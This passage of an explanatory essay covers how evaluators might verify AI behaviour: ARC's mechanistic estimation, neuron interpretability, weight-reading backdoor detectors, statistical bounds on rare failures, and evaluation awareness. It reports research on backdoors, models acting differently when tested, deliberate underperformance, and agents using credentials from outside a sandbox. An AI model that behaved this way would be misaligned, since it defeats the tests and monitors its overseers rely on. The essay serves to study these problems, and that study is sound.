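2. These lines divide the plane of possible inputs into regions. In most of them, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that the answer is always right.
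3. In the two remaining regions the answer is right everywhere only if a₀ and a₁ are equal. They are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048.
4. The network can therefore go wrong only in thin slivers next to the line x₀ = x₁. These make up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of all inputs, or 1 in 13,000.

This takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs. ARC also used the analysis to write ten weights by hand that always give the right answer. After that network receives both numbers, its two neurons compute ReLU(x1 - x0) and ReLU(x0 - x1). These are the same two neurons as in f, but each output subtracts one from the other instead of adding them as f does.

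ARC also has a stricter test for full understanding, called surprise accounting. It adds up, in bits, how surprising the facts checked in the weights are and how surprising the network's accuracy still is once those facts are known. For example, checking the sign of one weight adds 1 bit, and checking that two coefficients agree to within 1 part in 2,048 adds about 11. The explanation is complete if the total is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. The total for the 10-weight network is about 40 bits, and ARC finds it plausible that this matches the amount of selection.

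The next network has 32 weights, handles three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Going through the regions one by one is no longer good enough, because their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat many regions together, and got an estimate about as efficient as sampling. ARC considers this network more or less understood.

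The network for ten numbers has 16 neurons and 432 weights, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One holds the largest number so far, excluding the most recent, and others compute similar maximums that exclude a different position. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections that ARC could not interpret, and the small errors in the description of the first five add up. ARC could not turn its partial understanding into an estimate of the trained network's accuracy that was competitive with sampling, and it posed this as an open challenge.

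The network was still unexplained by ARC's standard in August 2026. That month, Paul Christiano announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was taking over as the organisation's executive director, and he wrote in the comments that explaining the AlgZoo models "would be a huge milestone for us". A commenter replied that a tool called ATLAS had already done it. According to the commenter's summary, ATLAS computes an accuracy of 0.953019 from the network's 432 weights, which exactly matches the figure from sampling.

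The exact match is a reason for caution. Sampling would take about 180 billion runs to determine the sixth decimal place. If the comparison used fewer, a difference of zero suggests that ATLAS was sorting the errors in one particular sample, which is easier than predicting how many there would be. A single estimate can also be close by luck, so ARC's challenge requires a method to match sampling on average over many versions of the network with noise added to the weights. The code for ATLAS is private, and the summary includes no such test.

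### The matching sampling principle

ARC's work is based on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. The first form of the conjecture says that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the list of its weights, that lets a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as sampling. More exactly, if the estimator is given the time needed for 1/ε² forward passes, its squared error must be at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what sampling achieves on average.

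ARC points out that this version is too easy to satisfy, because the explanation could state the average and the estimator could repeat it. ARC therefore splits the input into a context c and a remainder x, much like a system prompt and a user's message. The estimator must give the average over x for a randomly chosen c, and is judged by its average error over all contexts. If the context is 100 bits long, there are more than 10³⁰ averages to estimate. An explanation the size of the weights couldn't list them all, so it has to contain information that helps with most of them.

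The principle requires only that the estimator match sampling, because some facts about a network may have no explanation. Suppose that the output depends only on the first 10 of 100 input bits, follows no pattern, and happens to equal 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those bits. An explanation can include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, but beyond that the estimator can only try the combinations. If it has time for half of them, it will do slightly better than sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling even in cases like this would do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have much more structure.

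An explanation is useful only if it can be found, so a second version of the principle, called "train and explain", adds that for every training procedure there is an explaining procedure whose running time is at most proportional to that of the training. The explaining procedure runs alongside the training, with access to the same random choices, and builds up the explanation as the network develops. If the two took equally long, the cost of producing a model would double, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

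Wu and colleagues' conjecture likewise depends on having a record of the training, or of whatever process selected the weights. Somebody who downloads Kimi K3 gets the weights but no such record. If the conjecture holds only with that record, an evaluator needs more than premise 2 of the original argument provides, even to estimate averages.

An outside evaluator would also have to trust the explanation. ARC imagines a training procedure that searches many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusual by chance. A second procedure that tracks the search can record this, but there may be no short proof that the record is true. ARC accepts unverifiable explanations because its accuracy guarantee averages over training runs. That is reasonable for a developer who ran both procedures, but an evaluator who receives the explanation from the developer has to take the developer's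 word for it, much as with a certificate that a model has no hidden trigger. ARC estimates that requiring verifiable explanations would multiply the estimator's running time by the number of weights, which would make it too slow to use on Kimi K3.

### Christiano's two bets

According to Christiano, ARC's plan depends mainly on two bets. The first, which he considers very likely to be right, is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. People are often surprised by the result of a computation, such as where simulated billiard balls end up or how often random numbers are prime. In essentially every such case, he argues, somebody has eventually found an analysis that approximately agrees with the result. Nobody can derive from GPT-5.6's weights how often it solves a certain kind of maths problem, although anyone can measure it. Christiano nevertheless thinks that neural networks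 are only more complex than other computations, not different in kind.

The second bet is that finding the explanation of a phenomenon is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians have found thousands of phenomena by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights during training, now finds far more complicated ones, and ARC hopes gradient descent can find their explanations too. Christiano puts the chance of this at less than 50-50. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete, and thinks that if the approach fails, ARC may well know within 6 to 12 months.

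Even "less than 50-50" may be too optimistic. The phenomena that mathematicians noticed by hand were mostly simple enough to spot, which makes it less remarkable that people could also explain them. Training doesn't select for phenomena that people can notice. AlgZoo also supports lower odds, since a network with 432 weights takes very little compute to train, yet a group of specialists has not fully explained it. However, those specialists mostly analysed it by hand, and the bet is about automated methods that don't exist yet.

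The explanations ARC wants would be used to estimate behaviour rather than read by people. Christiano said that an explanation of a chess program should make it possible to predict how often the program beats another, using less computation than playing the games would take. If the program deliberately played badly in some situations, people could not learn this by reading the explanation, but the estimated chance of winning would drop in those situations. He hopes that one could similarly estimate the probability that an investigation of some incident would find something badly wrong, and see it jump when a model starts trying to take control. In the terms used earlier, such an estimate would be feasible without being graspable.

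One commenter dismissed the programme as a bet on P = NP. Christiano answered that it might well fail but has little to do with that question, and he seems to be right in the case of the matching sampling principle. If a network encodes a 3-SAT puzzle with 100 variables and exactly one solution, sampling would almost certainly never find that solution among the 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, and an estimator that only matches sampling may miss it too. The principle therefore doesn't imply a fast way to verify networks, and an estimate of this kind can't replace a proof where a single bad input would be unacceptable.

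Another objection was that the weights don't determine which computations count as serving people's intentions. The same action can be helpful, negligent or manipulative depending on what somebody wanted and on the circumstances, and a complete account of the computation wouldn't settle which it was. Christiano replied that ARC is starting with exactly defined phenomena and will then move to observable ones that are still easy to define. For properties without a good definition, he has some ideas about referring to whatever causes certain patterns in our observations, but he called this "far from a complete story". Other commenters asked whether the approach would still work for models that keep learning after release, or for many agents interacting over long periods. One also warned that a compact explanation of how a network does something difficult could help people build more efficient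 AI systems that do the same.

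## Reading mechanisms and hidden traits from the weights

ARC wants explanations that a computer can calculate with, even if nobody can read them. Most researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, want explanations that a person or another language model can use. Such an explanation might identify the part of a network that recognises a trigger phrase and trace how that part changes the answer. Its value to an evaluator depends on whether it predicts behaviour that nobody has observed yet. Evaluators also need to know whether a search that finds nothing suspicious is evidence that nothing is there.

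### Activations and weights

An activation is the number that a neuron outputs during one forward pass. For the input (0.7, 0.2), the two neurons of f have activations of 0.5 and 0. An evaluator has to run the network to get activations, so they cover only inputs that somebody has thought to try. The weights are the same for every input, and they contain any hidden trigger the network has, even one that nobody has ever typed.

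Many auditing tools read activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One learns to describe activations in ordinary language, and the other learns to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. In one benchmark where automated agents have to find out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. The descriptions can reveal information missing from a model's output, such as that it has detected a test, but only for inputs that somebody runs through the model.

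Some methods need very few runs of the network. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) studies attention heads in GPT-2 small that spread their attention widely and depend little on particular words. These heads behave similarly across texts, so one sample text is enough to approximate their combined effect. Researchers can then use the weights to find neurons that respond to the general character of a text, without first collecting texts that activate them. One such neuron distinguishes American from Commonwealth English.

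### Why one neuron can respond to unrelated things

Researchers originally hoped to explain networks neuron by neuron, but many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

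The leading explanation was superposition. A network may need to keep track of more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons. It can do so by storing each feature as a pattern across several neurons and letting the patterns overlap. Suppose that a network stores five features, A to E, in only two numbers. The two numbers define a point in a plane, and each feature has its own direction, 72° from the next, like the corners of a regular pentagon. When a feature is present, the point moves one unit in that direction. The next layer reads a feature by measuring how far the point lies in its direction:

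| Feature | Reading when only A is present | Reading when A and C are present |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| C | -0.81 | 0.19 |
| D | -0.81 | -0.5 |
| E | 0.31 | -0.5 |

If the next layer subtracts 0.31 from each reading and applies ReLU, it handles A alone correctly, giving 0.69 for A and zero for the rest. But when A and C are both present, it detects only B, which is absent. Training can still produce this arrangement if A and C rarely occur together, because the mistake then adds little to the average error.

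In a network like this, the neurons are the wrong parts to study, so researchers trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a list much longer than the list of neurons. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes early success on simple models, followed by disappointment in 2024 and 2025. Different teams produced different lists for the same model, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

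### Connections that may be noise

Even a perfect list of features would not explain how the features affect each other. In the pentagon, the presence of A raises the reading for B by 0.31, so the weights seem to contain a connection from A to B, but this is only a side effect of storing five features in two numbers. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. These weights affect the output, but they don't help the network and often make it slightly worse. Olah and colleagues think interference weights may be the main obstacle to understanding a model as a whole instead of one example at a time.

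Researchers trained two toy networks, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starting points. The useful connections were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic toy network, useful and interfering connections overlapped in size, so an analyst could not separate them by ignoring the small ones.

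Under one of their definitions, a connection is real if deleting it increases the network's average error. Checking this directly would mean testing every pair of features separately, and ten million features form about 100 trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues worry that large models will need billions of features. They also tried rules that need less computation, such as keeping the connections with the largest average effects, and got promising results on toy networks.

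It is less clear whether an evaluator can safely ignore interference weights. Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that an evaluator can do so for questions about alignment, but they are not fully convinced and say the claim needs serious scrutiny. They mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail.

The definition based on average error is a poor guide to rare behaviour. If the six-weight network's usual inputs all have the larger number first, deleting its last weight does not change the average error. By this definition the connection isn't real, even though it determines f(0, 1). Similarly, the weights behind a trigger that appears in one text in a billion would contribute almost nothing to a language model's average performance. An analyst can reasonably leave out such connections when explaining what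 a model usually does, but not when arguing that it never does something.

### Cammarata's case for studying neurons directly

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish the view he now rejects. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the underlying feature.

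Cammarata blames much of the remaining confusion on weak tools and an old architecture. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. When he retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, 99 to 100% of them were. He thinks many neurons in language models seem to detect a mixture of things because of how they develop during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

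In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI studied GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he has since examined a random sample of 500 of these neurons with modern AI tools, and estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. For the newer Qwen3-32B, his preliminary estimate is that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. The poles are a neuron's positive and negative sides, so a neuron with a different job on each side could count as two poles with one job each.

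These percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the Titanic, and treats its weak responses to other voyages and to steam engines as related offshoots. Some of its apparently unrelated jobs turned out to be detecting that the word "boat" comes next. One tool had missed this because it looked only at earlier text. He says that the score also changes with the cut-off for weak activations, and that he included a number mainly because early readers wanted one. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead sorts the texts that activate a neuron into clusters, such as causation and the use of prepositions, and explains each cluster separately.

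With a sample of 500, chance makes the 70% uncertain by only about 4 percentage points either way. The judging is a bigger concern, because people can find a common theme in almost any collection. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, among other things, and then notices that all of them come from Italy. A convincing test of that explanation would be whether it predicts how the neuron responds to other Italian products, and to similar products from elsewhere. The V-shape explanation has some support of this kind, since round shapes push the neuron the other way. People can also miss a theme that is there. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a researcher who knew little thermodynamics might look at something that tracks entropy and see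 no single concept.

The essay caused great excitement and considerable scepticism. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers it important work but warns that the change from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, since the models, tools and standard of judgement all differ. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the definition of a single meaning too loose. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports Jacob Hilton's estimate that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Naming neurons is only a first step if the standard is an estimate that can compete with sampling. ARC, where Hilton works, could not produce such an estimate from its partial description of an AlgZoo network.

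### From single neurons to combinations

Nanda also doubts that descriptions of individual neurons can give a complete picture. The Hindustan Times illustrates his worry with a deliberately odd example. In the example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with something that represents socks.

In the six-weight network, too, changing the last weight from 1 to 3 triples f(0, 1), although a correct description of each neuron stays correct. To predict the output, an evaluator also needs to know what each neuron contributes to it and which neurons can be active together. GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs and 5 × 10¹⁵ groups of three, far too many to check one at a time.

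Cammarata expects the task to get easier as it proceeds, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what the neurons around it could be doing, as in a crossword. He suggests that this could be most of what interpretability needs, but calls the idea highly speculative. He may well be right about how fast researchers will find explanations, but that does not limit what untested combinations of neurons can do.

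A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, with Cammarata among them, provides more systematic evidence. In the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each forward pass, and the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons and tested these in several ways:

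- Another model used the descriptions to tell whether a neuron would fire on a given text, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron.
- Models used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is a successful prediction about untried inputs, though only for one neuron at a time. The first is less impressive than it sounds because random text is an easy comparison: the description "Colorado" would score well against it even if the neuron also responded to Utah. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and their appendix includes a Colorado neuron with a rare second role involving tornadoes. Rare roles hardly affect an average score, but a safety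 evaluator would particularly want to know about them.

The closest thing to an outside check is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap studied both what activates neurons and what those neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. An automated description of the texts that activate it does not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

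This supports Cammarata's claim that neurons are readable, but their work on facts also gives some support to Nanda's objection. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, so even a single fact depends on a combination of neurons. However, most of the neurons involved had some recognisable connection to the fact.

### A language model that looks for backdoors

A language model could read a network's weights and report what is wrong with the network, instead of naming neurons. In *Weight Oracles*, a team at the University of Oxford trained a model with about 3 billion weights to read transformers with about 2,000 weights.

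They first asked the reader to work out the small network's outputs. When it had to compute a whole block of neurons in one pass, its accuracy stopped improving at 45%. The block adds a correction to its input, and a guess based on the input alone is right 45.1% of the time, so the reader had learned to ignore the neurons' weights. They then split the calculation into five passes, one for each table of weights, and used ordinary code for the steps in between. Accuracy on new networks rose to 99%. This shows that a language model can learn to extract numbers from weights, but running the small network would have produced its outputs with less computation.

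The second task was closer to what evaluators need. The team trained a reader to answer questions such as whether a network has dead neurons, using about 4,400 networks with ten kinds of deliberate but harmless flaws. None of these networks had a backdoor. They then tested the reader on 100 new networks, half of them with backdoors, and combined its answers to 13 questions into a suspicion score for each. The table gives the probability that a random network with a backdoor scores higher than a random clean one, which would be 0.5 if the reader were guessing.

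| Kind of backdoor | Best hand-made statistic | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the start of the text | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Same, trained to evade the statistics | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Same, with a training signal 50 times weaker | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Trigger at the end of the text | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The language model was more consistent across attacks than the statistics, with an overall figure of 0.81. It produced these warnings without anyone supplying a trigger, so it predicted something about unobserved behaviour. But it predicted only that a backdoor was likely, not what would trigger it or what it would do.

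In a separate test with only the first kind of backdoor, the reader detected 94% of the affected networks but also flagged 20% of the clean ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 networks have this kind of backdoor. The reader would flag 94 of them and 1,980 clean networks, so fewer than 5% of its warnings would be correct. A clean result would be more informative, lowering the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.08%. These figures apply only to backdoors like those in the test, and an attacker can choose another kind.

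Starting from the reader that had learned to simulate networks made detection worse overall, with a score of 0.73 instead of 0.81. This suggests that the successful version detects statistical signs of backdoors in the weights without working out how the network works, which is also the team's conclusion. They add that feeding in all the weights becomes computationally impractical beyond a few million, far below the size of current language models.

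### Splitting the weights and comparing versions

Parameter decomposition looks for mechanisms in the weights themselves. It tries to write a network's list of weights as a sum of simpler lists, ideally one for each mechanism. For f this is easy:

(1, -1, -1, 1, 1, 1) = (1, -1, 0, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, -1, 1, 0, 1).

The first part computes the output when x1 is larger, and the second when x2 is larger. The parts add up to the whole list, so the decomposition includes the second mechanism even if every test so far has used only the first. This is an advantage over a list of features collected from test inputs, but someone still has to work out what an unused part would do.

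Braun and colleagues proposed one version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, and Goodfire published *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, by Bushnaq and others, in June 2025. Larger networks may not divide into mechanisms as neatly as small ones. Olah and colleagues question the assumption that the weights of separate mechanisms add up to the weights of the network. In their example, a network has to double two features, and it stores one as the positive side of a number and the other as the negative side. A single weight of 2 doubles both, so this could count as one mechanism or two. In other arrangements, two mechanisms partly share a weight but would each need a different value, and the weight may be closer to the larger value than to the sum of the two.

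A simpler problem is to explain what changed when a developer fine-tuned a model, that is, gave an already trained model more training. According to *Weight Oracles*, Diff Interpretation Tuning (Goel and colleagues, 2025) trains models to describe in ordinary language how fine-tuning has changed their own weights. The version of f whose last weight is 3 shows why this could help. Subtracting the original weights from the new ones gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2), which shows which weight changed and by how much, without any test runs.

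The size of a difference can still mislead, as the doubled and halved weights of f showed. The method also needs the earlier version of the model. If that version already had a hidden trait, the trait would not appear in the difference, so finding no hidden trait there is evidence only about the fine-tuning.

### Searching for planted and deleted traits

Researchers can test an auditing method by deliberately giving a model a trait and seeing whether the method finds it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original. Some of the fine-tuned models had backdoors, some had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output, and some showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more generally. They found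 that fine-tuning reused functions that neurons already had, and they built auditing methods that find the trained behaviour from the weights. The neurons also helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. However, a planted trait is a favourable test case because the researchers know there is something to find and have the original model for comparison.

Their study of deleted knowledge is more revealing, because its result contradicted the standard test. They examined 23 public models whose developers had tried to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that the models' scores on a multiple-choice test of 1,987 questions had fallen towards the level of guessing. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the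 right answer still ranked first for most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

Part of the explanation was that, in the models that did best on the standard test, certain neurons responded 20 to 100 times more strongly to cybersecurity text than before, which added noise and disrupted the answer. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought the lost answers back, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect. Here an explanation of the mechanism led to a correct prediction about what a changed network would do. The study did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack. It also did not show that the other nine models had lost the knowledge, since a different measure might still detect it.

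Takehi's team at MIT also tested its reading of weights by changing them. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, GPT-6 Astra fixed a bug in a small language model by editing its weights, and the model's score on a popular maths test rose sixfold. That is better evidence of understanding than a correct label, because a wrong account of the bug would be unlikely to improve the score so much. However, the bug was already known, and the networks were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez of Oxford University, who was not involved, thinks Astra could probably do this only because its training included earlier experiments by people. Astra also failed to identify a sycophantic model from its weights alone, so a reader may do well on one kind of property and miss another.

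Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) gives priority to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less. Another is the need to explain why models have misbehaved in real incidents. For the first problem, the team is developing monitoring tools that inspect activations. Investigations of incidents begin after the behaviour has occurred.

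## What can be inferred from running the network

Most evidence about how a language model will behave comes from running it, which can be done without a theory of how it works. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter, so developers have to treat the situations they test as proxies for the rest. How much a set of tests shows depends partly on the number of tests and partly on how closely they resemble real use.

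### What a clean set of tests rules out

Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time somebody uses it, and that an evaluator runs n independent tests without seeing a failure. An upper limit on p follows in a few steps:

1. Each test is clean with probability 1 - p, so all n are clean with probability (1 - p)ⁿ.
2. For small p, this is very close to e^(-pn).
3. This equals 0.05 when pn = ln 20, which is about 3.
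4. So if p were greater than 3/n, a series of n tests would come out clean less than 5% of the time.

If a network passes all n tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After a million tests without a failure, the bound is 3 in a million, which allows for about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that.

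An evaluator would need three billion tests without a failure to lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion uses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives prices of $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. At those prices, a million tests with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output each would cost $28,000, and three billion would cost $84 million. Tests of agents that work for hours would cost far more.

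The derivation assumes that the tests are independent, but a thousand rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than the original question. It also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

The most important assumption is that the inputs in testing and in use come from the same distribution. For example, if an output above 1 counts as a failure, the version of the six-weight network f whose last weight is 3 fails on two ninths (22%) of inputs when x1 and x2 are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Twelve random tests have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. But if every test has the larger number first, a million tests will all pass. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate, which is correct for inputs of that kind, but people who enter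 the numbers in any order will see a failure 22% of the time.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

The rule of three ignores how close the model came to failing each test. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one run may comply in another, because the software picks tokens at random. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The paper's method measures this probability for a few hundred test queries, then extrapolates from the ten highest values to the highest expected among many more queries.

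In the extrapolation, the highest probability is written as a power of ten, and each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent by the same factor. Suppose that the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast for 10,000 queries is about 10⁻²·⁷, or 1 in 460, and for 100,000 it is about 1 in 60. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. According to this theory, the tail of a distribution can have only three shapes under fairly general conditions, and Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel shape.

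They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote the requests, and the targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. The method used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so those large errors were in forecasts of very small probabilities. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

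Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single forward pass. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted when the worst query's probability would exceed one half.

Jones and colleagues also forecast whether some system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A developer would most need a forecast when no system prompt in the test set had pushed the probability of such an answer above one half, and in those cases the errors were 0.14 and 0.18.

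Low probabilities can add up even if no query is especially dangerous. If each of 500,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99%. The team's forecasts of this combined risk, made from 1,000 test queries, were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average.

This method improves on counting passes, but the forecasts covered deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the test set. Jones and colleagues think extending the line to billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation. From 1,000 test queries, however, that would mean going a million times beyond the data, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. The method also doesn't help with a hidden trigger. If a model behaves well on every query that lacks a certain phrase, the ten worst of those queries don't show what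 happens when the phrase appears. Mechanistic estimates of rare events are meant to address this problem, but so far they work mainly on networks with random weights.

The forecasts also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues point out that people who try to misuse a model may adapt their queries to it, and that users may put it to new uses.

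### When a model can tell a test from real use

A test often contains signs that it is a test, such as an invented company or an obstacle that seems too convenient. These signs are part of the input, so the same weights can produce one output when the signs are present and another when they are absent. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested.

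In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which draws on its tests of models before release. In 96% of runs of one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The technical report behind AISI's post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

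At worst, runs in which the model considers the question provide no evidence about real use. Only 40,000 of a million clean tests would then count, and the bound would rise from 3 failures per million to 75. Even this bound assumes that the remaining 4% of tests are typical of real use.

The worst case may well be wrong. A model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, and it can conclude that it is without changing its behaviour. The 96% figure would also mean less if the model considered this just as often in ordinary use.

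Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5.2 raise the same difficulty. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach). The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole fall from 39% to 3.1%, but the test results can't show how much of the fall would carry over to real use.

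OpenAI has compared the two situations directly. In a study from November 2026, described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen examined whether six models respected warnings, both in a test and in similar cases from anonymised records of the programming tool Codex:

| | Test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test | 57.0 to 83.7% | 4.6 to 23.5% |
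| How often it respected warnings | 10.2 to 37.4 points lower than in real use | |

The models could therefore often tell test cases from real ones, but all six behaved worse in the test, whereas the usual fear is that models behave better when tested. Their beliefs about what the test measured seem to explain part of the gap. When a model correctly guessed that the aim was to respect warnings, it respected them 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in its input, it respected them only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for such an instruction. The test cases matched the real cases only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

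The test gave the wrong failure rate for each model, but models that scored higher in it still tended to do better in real use. OpenAI concludes that the test remained useful for comparing models. However, an evaluator who has to bound the number of failures needs an accurate rate.

Tests for dangerous abilities can instead make a model seem less capable than it is. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic warns in its 2026 risk report that a model could deliberately underperform, for example to improve its chances of release. The company adds that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

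Another weakness of counting what models write is that the counts depend on phrasing. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, remarked on being in a test about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6. According to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, Anthropic attributed the increase more to changes in how often the model refused requests and how it worded its refusals than to a change in how it reasoned about tests.

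The problem seems to be growing. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI explains that better models notice inconsistencies that earlier ones missed, so a newer model may find a test artificial even if it seemed realistic to an older one.

A model can also mistake a real environment for a test. Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude was told during cybersecurity evaluations that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. If a model treats simulated targets less carefully than real ones, its good behaviour in ordinary use would not show how it behaves in cases like these.

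### What an agent's behaviour leaves open

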